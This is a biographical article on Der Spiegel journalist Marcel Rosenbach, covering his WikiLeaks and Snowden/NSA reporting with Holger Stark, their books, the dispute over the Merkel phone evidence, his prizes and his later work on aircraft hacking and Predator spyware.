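# Marcel Rosenbach: career of a Der Spiegel investigative and technology journalist

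## Education, early years at Der Spiegel and the WikiLeaks releases, 1993 to 2011

Marcel Rosenbach, born in Koblenz in 1972, is a German journalist who joined the news magazine Der Spiegel in 2001. He became known for reporting on leaked secret documents. In 2010 he covered US military reports and diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks, the publishing platform founded by Julian Assange. From 2013 he covered the internal files that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US service that intercepts communications. Rosenbach wrote a book about each case with his colleague Holger Stark. They worked together so closely that, for most of their well-known stories, it is hard to tell who did what.

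### From Hamburg to Der Spiegel

Rosenbach studied political science and journalism at the University of Hamburg from 1993 to 1998. He then attended the Henri Nannen School, a journalism school in Hamburg, and worked for the daily Berliner Zeitung. English-language accounts call him an "editor" there, which is probably a translation of Redakteur, the usual German title for a staff journalist who may report, edit or do both. He moved to Der Spiegel three years after graduating from university.

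Der Spiegel is a Hamburg-based weekly news magazine, founded in 1947 and known for its investigations. It sold more than a million copies a week around the time Rosenbach arrived. In 1962, after the magazine reported on the poor readiness of the German armed forces, police raided its offices and arrested its founder, Rudolf Augstein, and several editors on charges of treason. The case collapsed, and the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, had to step down. Germans still treat the affair as a test of press freedom, and it remained a precedent for Der Spiegel reporters who covered national security.

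Rosenbach's two main subjects were national security and business, according to the European Press Prize's *Marcel Rosenbach*, a short profile that covers his work from 2001 onwards without dividing it into periods. The profile gives no titles for the business investigations. The security reporting is easier to trace because he and Stark later wrote about it themselves.

### Holger Stark and the intelligence beat

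Stark, two years older than Rosenbach, also came to Der Spiegel in 2001. He began as a Berlin correspondent and became deputy head of the Germany desk, or Ressort, in 2006 and its head in 2010, according to the NC Zeitgeist Foundation's *Holger Stark*. The European Press Prize profile lists no managerial post for Rosenbach, a difference in rank that matters for the WikiLeaks story.

Their interest in intelligence services predated their jobs at the magazine. In the introduction to their second book, *Der NSA-Komplex*, Rosenbach and Stark (2014) look back on twenty years of work on the subject. They recall hearing lectures at the University of Hamburg in the early 1990s by Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had turned against the agency and whom they call an early whistleblower. Rosenbach enrolled in 1993, so he would have heard the lectures at the very start of his studies. The two do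 not say that they attended together or already knew each other, so the passage does not show that their partnership began there. They first use the word "jointly" for the next item on their list, the Sauerland group.

This was an Islamist cell that planned attacks in Germany; German police arrested its members in 2007. The plot was one of the first subjects Rosenbach and Stark reported on together, and they write that tips from NSA surveillance brought the cell to light. Six years later, they became two of the agency's best-known critics in Germany.

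The second early story concerned GCHQ, the NSA's British partner, which intercepts communications. In May 2008 Der Spiegel reported that the German interior ministry wanted to combine the country's eavesdropping operations in one centre near Cologne. DW's *Germany Plans New Security Authority* (2008) relayed the main points. Germany had more than 75 surveillance offices, including those of the 16 states. Digital communication and new encryption threatened to leave police and intelligence services unable to read what they intercepted. The ministry, which oversaw the police and domestic intelligence, also wanted to take surveillance functions away from the BND, the foreign intelligence service. It would argue that a new authority modelled on the NSA could handle foreign and domestic eavesdropping in one place. A ministry spokesman told the news agency DPA that a merger was only at the "consideration"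 stage.

Rosenbach and Stark later explained that August Hanning, then state secretary at the interior ministry, had visited the British listening centre and come back enthusiastic and convinced that Germany needed something like it.

The best evidence of how much of this held up is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Aufbau neuer Strukturen des Bundes zur Telekommunikationsüberwachung* (2008), a parliamentary paper in which the government answered questions from the Greens. The Greens quoted an internal ministry document of 5 March 2008, prepared for a meeting of the federal and state interior ministers. It stated that two planned units for telecommunications surveillance could form the "nucleus" of a new authority, and that the NSA or GCHQ might serve as models. It advised going step by step because a new German surveillance authority would be politically sensitive. On 28 May, nine days after the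 Spiegel story appeared in print, the ministry had flatly denied to a parliamentary committee that such ideas existed.

In its answer of August the government did not dispute the quotation. It said that the ministry had no concepts for a new authority and that the organisation of the NSA and GCHQ could not be carried over to Germany. But it conceded that both services pooled complicated technology and highly qualified staff in the way the ministry expected of its own units. Those units were small, with 33 employees in a service centre that would run the equipment, and a head and nine staff in a competence centre for the experts. Der Spiegel was therefore right about the thinking inside the ministry. Officials had put the idea of a "German GCHQ" on paper, but they had no plan with a budget and a building.

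Rosenbach's role in the 2008 story is less certain. DW credited the magazine and named no reporter. Rosenbach and Stark write that "we" reported it and count it among "our own stories", but elsewhere in the same introduction they use "we" for what Der Spiegel revealed as a magazine, so the word may mean the two of them or the newsroom. They probably contributed, but without a byline to confirm it, it is safer to credit the story to Der Spiegel.

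Later, while reading the Snowden documents, the two reporters found a top-secret reference to the story, which noted that Der Spiegel had brought GCHQ brief fame in Germany.

### The WikiLeaks releases of 2010

WikiLeaks had existed since 2006. The media scholar Arne Hintz describes its original method in *Zwischen Transparenz, Informationskontrolle und politischer Kampagne*. Whistleblowers submitted files through a system that used encryption to hide their identities. WikiLeaks then published the raw documents online and left the public to form its own view. Most of the early releases mattered mainly in one country or region. They dealt with corruption in Kenya, the illegal dumping of toxic waste in Ivory Coast and the role of Iceland's banks in the country's financial crisis.

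WikiLeaks drew worldwide attention in April 2010 with a video from Baghdad. The video shows the crews of US Apache helicopters firing on two Reuters employees and other unarmed civilians (Ridder, 2011, *Die „whistleblowing“-Plattform WikiLeaks*). Der Spiegel's involvement began with the much larger releases later that year.

The Afghan war logs, published in July 2010, and the Iraq war logs, published in October, were internal field reports by US forces on the daily course of the two wars. The diplomatic cables, which WikiLeaks and its partners began to publish on 28 November 2010, were reports from American embassies to the State Department. There were a quarter of a million cables, according to *WIKILEAKS. Julian Assanges Krieg gegen Geheimhaltung*, Weltkiosk's press release for the German edition of a book by Guardian journalists Luke Harding and David Leigh.

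All this material came from the US soldier Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley. Rosenbach and Stark put the total that Manning passed to WikiLeaks at three quarters of a million documents. Besides the cables, there were about half a million documents, mostly war logs, which was too many for any newsroom to read line by line in a few weeks.

That is one reason why WikiLeaks changed its procedure. It gave the Afghan logs in advance to Der Spiegel, the Guardian and the New York Times. For the cables, Le Monde in France and El País in Spain were also partners. The newspapers searched the raw material and turned it into articles. For a time, Hintz notes, WikiLeaks released only documents that the newspapers had already worked through and published. Journalists, rather than the activists, thus came to decide what the public would see and in what form.

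Der Spiegel's fact-checking department had about 80 full-time posts in 2010, and the Columbia Journalism Review thought that no other newsroom in the world was likely to have a bigger one. Fact-checking leaked files involves confirming both that they are authentic and that the events in them happened as described, because a genuine military field report can still contain an error or a soldier's one-sided account.

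People disagreed about whether newspapers should have the power to select and edit leaked documents. Hintz explains that many media activists want the public to have the documents directly because they think editors at established outlets select and distort. But direct release can endanger people who appear in the files, and readers without background knowledge can do little with a military report. Hintz finds support for both sides in later cases. In 2016 WikiLeaks released 300,000 emails from Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. The scholar Zeynep Tufekci called this irresponsible because the emails contained private information about millions of people and little of public interest. The same year, newspapers handled the Panama Papers, which concerned offshore finance, with great restraint, and Hintz criticises them for odd choices of emphasis and for losing interest quickly. Der Spiegel's 2010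 arrangement fell between these two approaches.

Sources differ on how senior Rosenbach's role in the coverage was. The European Press Prize describes him as part of the Spiegel team that worked on the war logs and the cables. The NC Zeitgeist Foundation names only Stark as coordinator of the magazine's coverage in 2010. According to the publisher's text for Rosenbach and Stark's *Staatsfeind WikiLeaks* (2011), both men coordinated the coverage and met Assange many times.

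Only the publisher's text says that Rosenbach shared the coordination of the coverage with Stark. He may well have done so, but a publisher has good reason to present a book's two authors as equals, and short biographies of journalists tend to be generous to their subject. Stark's role fits his position, since he became head of the Germany desk that year. The European Press Prize profile describes Rosenbach only as a member of the team, the foundation's profile of Stark does not describe his part in the coverage, and none of the three credits Rosenbach alone with a particular article, negotiation or discovery.

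The WikiLeaks research gave both reporters useful contacts, including the documentary filmmaker Laura Poitras, whom they met in passing and turned to in 2013 for access to the Snowden documents.

### "Staatsfeind WikiLeaks"

Deutsche Verlags-Anstalt (DVA) in Munich published *Staatsfeind WikiLeaks*, by the two Der Spiegel reporters, at the beginning of 2011. The full title translates as "Enemy of the State WikiLeaks: How a Group of Net Activists Challenges the Most Powerful Nations in the World". The catalogue entry for the second printing (2011) lists the magazine's own publishing house, SPIEGEL-Verlag, beside DVA. An English excerpt appeared in January, about two months after the first cables.

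The book has 334 pages and is roughly chronological. After a foreword called "WikiLeaks and us" and an opening chapter, Rosenbach and Stark cover Assange's life in about thirty pages, under the heading "The Wizard of Oz". They then go back to the platform's founding and its early opponents, including the BND and the Swiss bank Julius Bär. Most of the rest covers 2010. Three chapters, about a third of the book, deal with the Afghan reports, the crisis inside WikiLeaks around the Iraq release, and the cables, codenamed "Project 8". The last chapters cover the backlash against WikiLeaks and its relations with politics and the media.

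The authors had met Assange repeatedly and had taken part in the events they describe, which gave them material that an outside writer could not have had. But they were also writing about a partner of their own magazine, in a book that the magazine helped to publish, which raises the question of whether they kept enough distance from their subject.

Their portrait of Assange suggests that they did. Nadia Al-Massalmeh, who reviewed the book for the German magazine *fusznote* (2011), saw in it a dominant, single-minded man who in effect was WikiLeaks. She cites a passage in which Assange calls himself the "heart and soul" of the organisation, lists founder, spokesman, first programmer and financier among his roles, and crudely tells anyone who objects to get lost. Rosenbach and Stark also looked for what had shaped him, and describe a nomadic childhood on Australia's east coast, a mother with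 hippie leanings and a strong sense of justice, and a custody dispute over his child.

Three years later, in *Der NSA-Komplex*, Rosenbach and Stark were still ambivalent about Assange. They ranked him among the outstanding early figures of a generation that regarded the internet as its own free space, and argued that Snowden's disclosures had vindicated him after many people had written him off as paranoid. But they also wrote of his "tirades" and compared him, not altogether kindly, to a digital Che Guevara.

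Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, gave a well-informed early assessment of the first book. Aftergood (2011) reports in *Der Spiegel on “Staatsfeind WikiLeaks”* that the book quotes Assange calling him "too close to the center of power" and no independent fighter for freedom of information. Assange also called him jealous. Aftergood did not dwell on these remarks and praised the book as interesting and perceptive. He described Rosenbach and his co-author as "neither fans nor opponents" of WikiLeaks, and wrote that they had gone out of their way to find new information about its origins and had presented contrasting views.

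Aftergood was not a neutral judge of Assange after those remarks, and a critic of Assange might welcome any book that did not idealize him. Still, Aftergood praised the book when he could easily have complained that it printed an insult to him.

He also quoted what is probably the book's main idea, Rosenbach and Stark's claim that WikiLeaks "has changed journalism, but journalism has also changed WikiLeaks". Later events support both parts of it. Hintz records that the New York Times, the Guardian and Al Jazeera set up their own digital letterboxes for anonymous files. WikiLeaks had for a while accepted the editing it was founded to avoid.

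*Staatsfeind WikiLeaks* competed with several other books that year, including *Inside WikiLeaks*, a memoir by Assange's former associate Daniel Domscheit-Berg. In a German review of Charlie Beckett and James Ball's *WikiLeaks* (2012), a scholar dismissed the first wave of first-hand accounts as often sensational. That description fits a memoir like Domscheit-Berg's better than a book by two reporters, and it would be unfair to apply it to *Staatsfeind WikiLeaks*.

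Al-Massalmeh's criticism was more specific. She found the events clearly explained and recommended the book to readers who knew little about the subject, but she thought Manning got too little space. She pointed out that Manning was WikiLeaks' most important source and that the platform had become widely known only through Manning's documents. The book has a section of more than twenty pages titled "The greatest betrayal in the history of the USA", which is almost certainly about the leak, but her complaint about proportion has some force. Assange, whom the reporters had met many times, has his own chapter early in the book. Manning had been in custody since May 2010, before Der Spiegel published its first article on the war logs.

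## The Snowden documents and the book on the NSA, 2013 to 2014

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, flew to Hong Kong in the spring of 2013 with a few hundred thousand internal documents from the agency and its partners in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. There he met the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the documentary filmmaker Laura Poitras, and the first articles appeared in the Guardian and the Washington Post in early June. Der Spiegel had none of the documents, so Rosenbach and Stark had to ask for them.

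### The trip to Rio and the agreement with Poitras

Rosenbach and Stark write in the introduction to *Der NSA-Komplex* that an old acquaintance called them on a Saturday in mid-June, as they were returning from the annual conference of Netzwerk Recherche, a German journalists' association. The acquaintance said that Greenwald was willing to meet them. The next morning they flew to Rio de Janeiro, where Greenwald lived, with hard drives, laptops, an encrypted phone and encryption software in their hand luggage.

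Greenwald came to a hotel on the Copacabana two hours late, carrying the files in a rucksack. He told them that someone had broken into his house that day and stolen a computer. He pointed out several documents that concerned Germany but asked them to understand that they would have to get these some other way. They flew home the next morning without any documents. Football fans on the beach had been celebrating Spain's win over Uruguay, which dates the meeting to 16 June.

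Back in Berlin they approached Poitras, who held the documents, already knew them slightly and had heard about the flight to Rio. She asked about their earlier work, their experience with domestic security and the kind of contacts they had in German and European agencies, but she did not ask for names. They proposed that she write with them for Der Spiegel as a freelance co-author, and she agreed. The reporters think it helped that they had used encrypted email and chat for years.

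No one else has confirmed this account in detail, but reporters trying to flatter themselves would be unlikely to centre it on a failed trip to Brazil.

### Working with the files

The files were mostly PowerPoint presentations and entries from the NSA's internal wiki and intranet. They included invitations to staff barbecues and a report that the agency had hacked the Mexican president's email. Rosenbach and Stark valued the documents for their candour, since the NSA employees who wrote them had never expected a journalist or any foreigner to read them. The two also noticed that the employees wrote with colleagues and superiors in mind. This is a reason for caution, because units may exaggerate when they report their own successes.

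The reporters therefore needed help to understand the documents. According to *Der Spiegel journalists on walking the fine line between informing the public* (Warner, 2014), they consulted former US intelligence officials, experts in Congress, engineers at companies such as Google, former hackers and the NSA itself. Before publishing each story, they gave the agency the gist and invited corrections and requests to leave things out.

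This meant an argument by email or conference call every Friday, when the magazine went to press. The White House was sometimes involved as well. On one call the NSA's spokeswoman announced that a large number of government employees were on the line. When the reporters asked who these people were, she said she could not tell them at this time. GCHQ was even less forthcoming. When the reporters requested a background briefing at the White House, they were told that the team had no time "this week", and that remained the answer throughout 2013. American newspapers got such briefings regularly. Shortly before Christmas the NSA finally let the two reporters visit its headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland.

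They also had occasional contact with Snowden by encrypted chat. One Friday evening in November he sent them a short manifesto, which Der Spiegel printed in its next issue.

Their rule was to describe secret operations when they thought the public had an interest in debating them, but not to help the declared enemies of democracies or do the work of other intelligence services. Der Spiegel (2014) described the same practice in a letter of 28 January to Hans-Georg Maassen, then head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, who had evidently asked for access to the documents. The editor-in-chief refused, and wrote that the magazine had contacted the NSA before every publication and had then dropped specific facts and documents in a number of cases. Readers cannot check those decisions because nobody has published a list of what the magazine left out.

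Stark went further in the interview with Warner, telling her that she would find nothing in their reporting related to counterterrorism because he considered disrupting plots legitimate. That is true of the subjects they chose, but less so of the methods they exposed. One of their main articles describes Blarney, a programme that relies on at least one US telecommunications company cooperating. The NSA listed counterterrorism among Blarney's purposes.

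### "Codename 'Apalachee'"

*Codename ‘Apalachee’* (Poitras, Rosenbach and Stark, 2013), published on 26 August 2013, began with an office tower on Third Avenue in New York, where the European Union's delegation to the United Nations had opened new premises in September 2012. The NSA already had the floor plans and had made enlarged copies of the areas that housed the data servers. The agency called the mission "Apalachee" and the EU embassy in Washington "Magothy".

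According to an NSA overview from September 2010, the agency had bugged both buildings, copied hard disks in New York and tapped the internal computer cables in Washington. A virtual private network, an encrypted link across the internet, connected the two missions. If the NSA's technicians lost access to one building, for example after a software update, they used this network to get back in through the other. They noted that they had done this several times. The three reporters wrote that it remained unclear whether the agency had reached the EU's main network in Brussels.

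NSA technicians had broken the encryption on the UN's internal video conferencing system. Within about three weeks, the number of communications they decrypted rose from 12 to 458. In 2011 they had also caught Chinese spies spying on the UN and tapped into what the Chinese were collecting. The NSA also targeted the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, giving arms control the highest priority.

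Diplomats had long assumed that somebody was listening at the UN, but the article mattered because it contradicted Barack Obama. He had told reporters on 9 August that the people at the NSA had no interest in anything other than preventing terrorist attacks. Poitras and colleagues used the floor plans and the video conferences to show that this was untrue. The White House hardly tried to defend the statement. A spokeswoman replied that the United States gathered foreign intelligence "just like any other nation", a reasonable position that differed from the president's.

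One claim in the article has weaker support. Der Spiegel had found a State Department directive among the WikiLeaks cables of 2010. Hillary Clinton had approved the directive in July 2009, and it asked diplomats to collect phone numbers, passwords and biometric data from UN officials. The authors write that the NSA documents "clearly show" that the directive served as a basis for secret operations. The operations they describe match the request, but they quote no NSA document that refers to the directive.

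### The chancellor's phone

On 23 October 2013 Der Spiegel published its best-known story of the affair, reporting on its website that US intelligence had probably targeted Angela Merkel's mobile phone. The cover story, *The NSA's Secret Spy Hub in Berlin* (2013), followed four days later and explained the evidence, which was mainly one entry, apparently from a database in which the NSA recorded its targets.

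| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selector value | Merkel's mobile number | What the agency was to look for |
| Format | Raw phone number | The type of selector |
| Subscriber | GE Chancellor Merkel | The person behind the number |
| Ropi | S2C32 | The office that wanted the information, the European States Branch |
| National Sigint Requirements List | 2002 | The year the order joined the list of targets |
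| Status | A | Active |
| Target Office of Primary Interest | F666E | The unit that was to do the work |

"F6" stood for the Special Collection Service, which the NSA and the CIA ran together from some 80 US embassies and consulates. One of its teams worked in Berlin, and the magazine concluded that the team was using the roof of the US embassy, beside the Brandenburg Gate, as a listening post. Merkel's staff confirmed that she used the number more than any other, mainly to text ministers and party colleagues.

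Der Spiegel acknowledged that the entry did not show whether the NSA had recorded Merkel's conversations or only who called whom and when. It also acknowledged that the field for the intentions of Germany's leaders was blank in a White House list of intelligence priorities, which suggested that nobody had asked for her to be monitored.

The magazine did not address a third problem. Merkel became chancellor only in November 2005, so someone must have added that title to the 2002 entry later. In February 2014 the Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcaster NDR explained this by saying that the NSA had begun with Gerhard Schröder, who was chancellor in 2002, and put in Merkel's name when she succeeded him. But according to the federal prosecutor, Harald Range, the number had belonged to the headquarters of Merkel's party, the CDU, since 1999, and Schröder was a Social Democrat. The NSA may have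 monitored both leaders, but this entry was probably about Merkel from the start.

Rosenbach's share of the story is harder to determine. The cover story is credited to "SPIEGEL Staff". Der Spiegel later said that several of its reporters had found signs of the surveillance in June 2013 and investigated with Jacob Appelbaum, a freelance journalist and encryption expert. The Berlin bureau chief, Nikolaus Blome, and the reporter Jörg Schindler took the findings to Merkel's spokesman. Rosenbach and Stark write that "we" revealed the monitoring in Der Spiegel, and Warner describes them as two of the team's lead journalists. Rosenbach was clearly one of the main people on the story, but a larger group worked on it than on the August article.

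The visit to the spokesman set off one or two weeks of diplomacy, depending on when it took place. The cover story dates the visit to 10 October, while the later statement dates it to 17 October. The later date fits better, because the calls between Berlin and Washington then run without a gap from the visit to Merkel's complaint on 23 October. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, at first indicated to the Germans that Washington would deny any report. After a weekend of checking, she would rule out surveillance only for the present and the future. According to Merkel's office, Obama told her that he had known nothing about the surveillance and would have stopped it if he had.

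In public, too, the United States denied only current and future monitoring of the chancellor's communications. *Hinweise auf Abhörmaßnahmen durch US-Geheimdienste gegen Frau Bundeskanzlerin Dr. Angela Merkel* (2013), a memo from the federal prosecutor's office (Generalbundesanwalt), records that a US spokeswoman gave this assurance but expressly declined to speak about the past. Within days, DW's *US denies Obama knew of spying* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on US officials, that the NSA had ended the operation after a White House review discovered it that summer.

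### The dispute over the evidence

Range opened a criminal investigation in June 2014. On 11 December he told his annual press conference that the document the public had taken as proof of the tapping was not an authentic NSA order and did not come from an NSA database. He said a Spiegel journalist had produced it from an NSA document the journalist had seen. The magazine had refused to answer questions or hand over the original, citing the press's right to protect its sources. Some foreign websites left out that the journalist had worked from an NSA document and reported that Der Spiegel might have faked its evidence.

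Der Spiegel replied that it had never claimed to have given the government an original. Blome and Schindler had handed over a transcription of the database entry and told Merkel's spokesman what it was. Other newspapers, including Bild, then obtained the transcription and printed it as though it were the NSA's own document, but Der Spiegel had never published it. The magazine also pointed out that Range had explicitly denied that the paper was a fake when a journalist asked him directly.

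The record mostly supports the magazine. Its October 2013 cover story, written long before anyone raised doubts, mentioned that the research had been "summarized on a single sheet of paper". The magazine was less careful in the January 2014 letter to Maassen, in which the editor-in-chief wrote that it had given the Chancellery "the excerpt" from an NSA database, without mentioning that this was a copy. A prosecutor who read that could fairly have expected something more official than a typed sheet.

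Most people assumed that the entry came from Snowden's documents, and DW reported at the time that Der Spiegel had described it that way. Greenwald, who knew the archive, has since said that it did not come from Snowden. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already concluded that there must be a second leaker. Rosenbach and Stark's wording also suggests this, since they write in the book that they "received" the excerpt in early October 2013, months after they had begun work on Poitras's files. The cover story attributed only "most" of its material to Snowden. The June date in the magazine's later statement does not contradict this, since the reporters may have had a first hint in June and received the entry itself only in October. A second source is likelier, though no one has identified the person. It would also explain why the magazine was so unwilling to show the original, which could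 have led investigators to whoever had supplied it.

Other documents gave the story some support. In March 2014 Rosenbach, Stark and Poitras reported on Nymrod, an NSA system for finding information about named people that listed Merkel among 122 leaders. The Intercept (2014), a website Greenwald and Poitras had helped found, reported more than 300 citations for her. These came from intelligence reports and transcripts, so they show that the agency was interested in her but not that it tapped her phone.

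Range closed the case on 12 June 2015. His office said it could not prove the allegation to the standard of criminal law, according to DW's *Prosecutors close Merkel phone tap probe* (2015). The published Snowden documents contained no evidence solid enough for a court. The prosecutors also did not accept American remarks as a confession, including one by US ambassador John Emerson, who in February 2014 had listed Merkel's phone among the "stupid things" his country had done. Reuters (2015) reported that Range had received no further details from the Spiegel reporter, the BND or Snowden. Examining the phone might have helped, but a parliamentary inquiry heard in 2016 that the Chancellery had declined an offer from the Federal Office for Information Security to do so.

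Range had good reason to close the case, since he had no original document and no witness. But Der Spiegel's central claim, that the NSA had targeted Merkel's phone, is still very probably true. The US government had every incentive to deny the surveillance outright, yet it would deny only current and future monitoring. Nobody outside the agency can say how long the monitoring lasted or what it picked up.

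### "Der NSA-Komplex"

DVA published Rosenbach and Stark's second book at the end of March 2014, while Range was still deciding whether to investigate. The subtitle translates as "Edward Snowden and the Road to Total Surveillance". The book's eight chapters cover Snowden's youth and flight, then the NSA's methods and targets, and then Germany.

The book's central thesis is that the intelligence services of the great powers came to do whatever was technically feasible. Under the rule of law, the authorities are supposed to have a reason to suspect someone before they monitor them. Rosenbach and Stark argue that since the attacks of 11 September 2001 the agencies have reversed this order, storing as much as they can because anyone might become a suspect later. Analysts no longer had to enter every target by hand, and instead listed the numbers and addresses that the system should leave out.

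The best example is Tempora, a GCHQ programme that copied data from fibre-optic cables and gave NSA analysts full access. In 2012 it took in 40 billion items a day. The agencies kept the full content for about three days. According to the book, they didn't keep it longer only because they had run out of storage, which they were expanding.

The thesis fits Tempora much better than it fits the stories that made the two reporters famous. Merkel's entry in the database named one person, the office that wanted the information and the unit that was to collect it. The EU missions were also chosen targets. This was traditional espionage with better equipment. Stark himself complicated the argument in an interview, *New NSA scandals* (Griebeler, 2014). He said that the White House issued a table of priorities every six months and that the NSA generally did nothing the White House had not approved.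 The two claims are compatible if technology determined what the agencies collected and politics determined what they read, but in that case feasibility was not the only test.

The most prominent critic was Maassen, whom Der Spiegel invited to review the book two months after refusing his request. In *NSA Book Review*, Maassen (2014) praised it as comprehensive and good at putting the disclosures in context, though he found little spectacularly new. He objected to what he saw as gushing admiration for Snowden and exaggerated fears of a surveillance society. In further extracts reprinted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he complained that the disclosures had given the public a one-sided view of the US and Britain. He thought Germans should secure their own data instead of criticising their friends.

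He had a point about the admiration. The introduction presents Snowden as the representative of a radically moral generation, compares him to a sober human rights lawyer and reports that he twice scored above 145 in an IQ test. But the book also includes unflattering details. The first chapter describes a young CIA employee preoccupied with his off-road car and the price of fast food, and it corrects his father's rosy account of his schooling.

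Maassen is half right about the surveillance society. The authors' most sweeping sentences, which say that any call or chat may one day matter to an agency, go beyond what a three-day store made possible in 2012. They were describing where surveillance was heading as much as what it could already do. As for one-sidedness, they concede only in a parenthesis that China and Russia probably behave much the same. The imbalance came largely from the source, since Snowden had worked for the NSA and had no Russian files to leak.

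Maassen was hardly a detached reader, since he appears on the second page of the introduction. He is having breakfast in Berlin with Keith Alexander, the head of the NSA, who dismisses the still unnamed leaker as a minor traitor from Hawaii. Rosenbach and Stark compare the meeting to one between the chief executive of Volkswagen and a local car dealer, with Maassen as the dealer.

Werner Koep-Kerstin reviewed the book more favourably in a journal of the Humanist Union (Humanistische Union), a German civil liberties organisation. In the review, *Der Weg in die totale Überwachung* (2014), he asks what the surveillance was for, since the US government had at first credited it with stopping 54 terrorist attacks and only four of those cases held up. He accepts the answer in the book's final chapter, that the United States was seeking global dominance in information. He also credits the book with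 a coherent account of how closely German, British and American services had worked together for decades.

The second compliment is deserved, because Stark called Germany both a victim and a "co-perpetrator", which also answers part of Maassen's complaint. The first calls for more caution, because the NSA described its vision as "information superiority" in an internal presentation, where organisations tend to exaggerate. The break-ins at the EU missions and the decryption of UN conferences are stronger evidence, since neither had much to do with terrorism.

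## Prizes, work since 2014 and current position

Rosenbach has two journalism prizes to his name. Both go back to the NSA reporting of 2013, and he shared both with Stark.

### Prizes and juries

The trade magazine medium magazin named Rosenbach and Stark its Journalists of the Year in December 2013. Der Spiegel announced the award on 20 December, six months after the two had come home from Rio without any documents. The European Press Prize profile dates the award to 2014, but 2013 is correct. *Die Stamm-Jury* (2024), medium magazin's list of jury members, gives both men as Journalist of the Year 2013, and the roll of winners in *Die Jury der „Journalisten des Jahres“ 2016* (2016) has the same year. The 2014 date may be that of the ceremony, since prizes announced just before Christmas are usually presented in the new year.

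Neither list gives the jury's reasons. They were presumably the NSA stories of that year, including the one on Merkel's phone.

Former winners may sit on the jury in later years, as both men did for 2024, but in return they are mostly ineligible to win again. The 2016 rules excluded anyone who had already been Journalist of the Year, and by 2024 the magazine made exceptions only for members of a winning team and for the top category. Rosenbach's lack of a second award from medium magazin is therefore weak evidence about the quality of his later work.

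In 2014 he also won the Henri Nannen Prize for investigative reporting, awarded by the magazine Stern and its publisher, Gruner + Jahr. He shared it with nine others, listed in the Nannen Preis' *Liste aller Preisträger 1977-2018* as Jacob Appelbaum, Nikolaus Blome, Hubert Gude, Ralf Neukirch, René Pfister, Laura Poitras, Jörg Schindler, Gregor Peter Schmitz and Stark. The list credits Der Spiegel without naming an article, and the European Press Prize profile mentions only the magazine's "NSA reporting team". The prize was probably for the Merkel story, since Appelbaum, Blome and Schindler had all played a part in it. If so, the list is the best available indication of who worked on that cover story, which Der Spiegel credited only to its staff.

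Stark also won Nannen prizes in 2011 and 2018, both without Rosenbach. Eleven people won the 2011 prize for Der Spiegel, in the documentation category, a few months after the WikiLeaks releases. In 2018 Stark won with a team from another newspaper. Rosenbach's name appears only once in the list, which runs to 2019 despite its title.

"Codename 'Apalachee'", the article on NSA spying against the EU and the UN, made the European Press Prize shortlist in 2014 but did not win. The profile presents the shortlisting as Rosenbach's, although he wrote the article with Poitras and Stark.

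Rosenbach also has a page on the German Television Prize website, almost certainly because he was a juror and not because he won a third award. Deutscher Fernsehpreis (2005) announced that the prize's founders, the broadcasters ARD, ZDF, RTL and Sat.1, had appointed him to a nine-member jury for 2005 and 2006. The other jurors included directors, producers and the actress Ulrike Folkerts. The press release mentions earlier prizes for two of them but none for Rosenbach.

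Rosenbach was not yet reporting on intelligence services when he served on a television jury in early 2005. According to SDF's *Connected Into a Shared Future* (2011), the speakers' page of a conference in Seoul, he covered business, media and new media for Der Spiegel before he turned to security in 2006. The European Press Prize profile lists all these subjects together. The 2006 change is also consistent with his first recorded work with Stark, which was on the Sauerland plot of 2007.

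The conference page also describes both reporters as the point of contact between WikiLeaks and Der Spiegel from early 2010. This supports their publisher's claim that they shared the coordination, but only weakly, because Rosenbach went to Seoul as co-author of the WikiLeaks book and the page's wording may come from the publisher's publicity.

### After Stark

Stark became Der Spiegel's Washington bureau chief and in 2017 left for the weekly Die Zeit, where he became deputy editor-in-chief and head of the investigative team, according to the NC Zeitgeist Foundation. He and Rosenbach could still write together while he was in Washington, but his move to a competitor ended that. Neither man seems to have spoken of a quarrel.

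Rosenbach had other writing partners well before 2017. After the Snowden disclosures, he, Sven Becker and Jörg Schindler interviewed Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who represented Snowden, and Thomas Drake, a former NSA employee. They asked Radack about the NSA's argument that finding a needle in a haystack requires a lot of hay. She answered that nobody finds a needle by making the haystack bigger, and that the real purposes of the data collection were "population control" and economic espionage. Drake added that German engineering made Germany a tempting target. The blog Afflictor reprinted part of the interview.

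Those are the views of Radack and Drake. Rosenbach and Stark had argued instead in *Der NSA-Komplex* that the agencies collected whatever technology allowed them to collect. The blogger complained that the interviewers had not followed up on Radack and Drake's answers. In the reprinted passage, at least, the interviewers did not ask for evidence for a very large claim about motive.

### Hacking a passenger plane

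In the spring of 2015, Rosenbach and Gerald Traufetter wrote about whether a hacker could take control of a passenger plane. The FBI was investigating Chris Roberts, an American IT expert who claimed to have broken into the entertainment system of an airliner several times and manipulated the engines in flight. Rosenbach and Traufetter also wrote about Hugo Teso, a Spanish pilot who worked for a data security firm in Berlin. Teso had written a smartphone app, PlaneSploit, and used it to simulate an attack on a plane's steering system.

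In the passage that Afflictor reprinted, Rosenbach and Traufetter wrote that terrorists could "in theory" use such an app to cause a crash, and they left open whether Roberts had done what he said. This caution was sensible, since Teso had worked with simulations and Roberts had offered only his word. They were less careful at the start of the paragraph, where they wrote that Teso had "demonstrated" that a hijacker would not even need a computer, which a simulation cannot prove about a real aircraft. Their criticism of the industry was easier to defend. Hackers had discussed attacks on cockpit computers at conferences for years, while airlines and manufacturers played down or ignored the warnings.

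### The Predator Files

By 2023 Rosenbach was reporting on private companies that sold surveillance tools to governments. That October he published *The Predator Files* with Sven Becker, Rafael Buschmann, Max Hoppenstedt and Nicola Naber, an investigation into who had developed, financed and sold Predator, a spyware program that takes over mobile phones (Becker, Buschmann and colleagues, 2023). Der Spiegel and the French website Mediapart had obtained thousands of court documents, interrogation transcripts and company presentations and shared them with European Investigative Collaborations, a network of newsrooms. Specialists from Amnesty International helped with the technical analysis.

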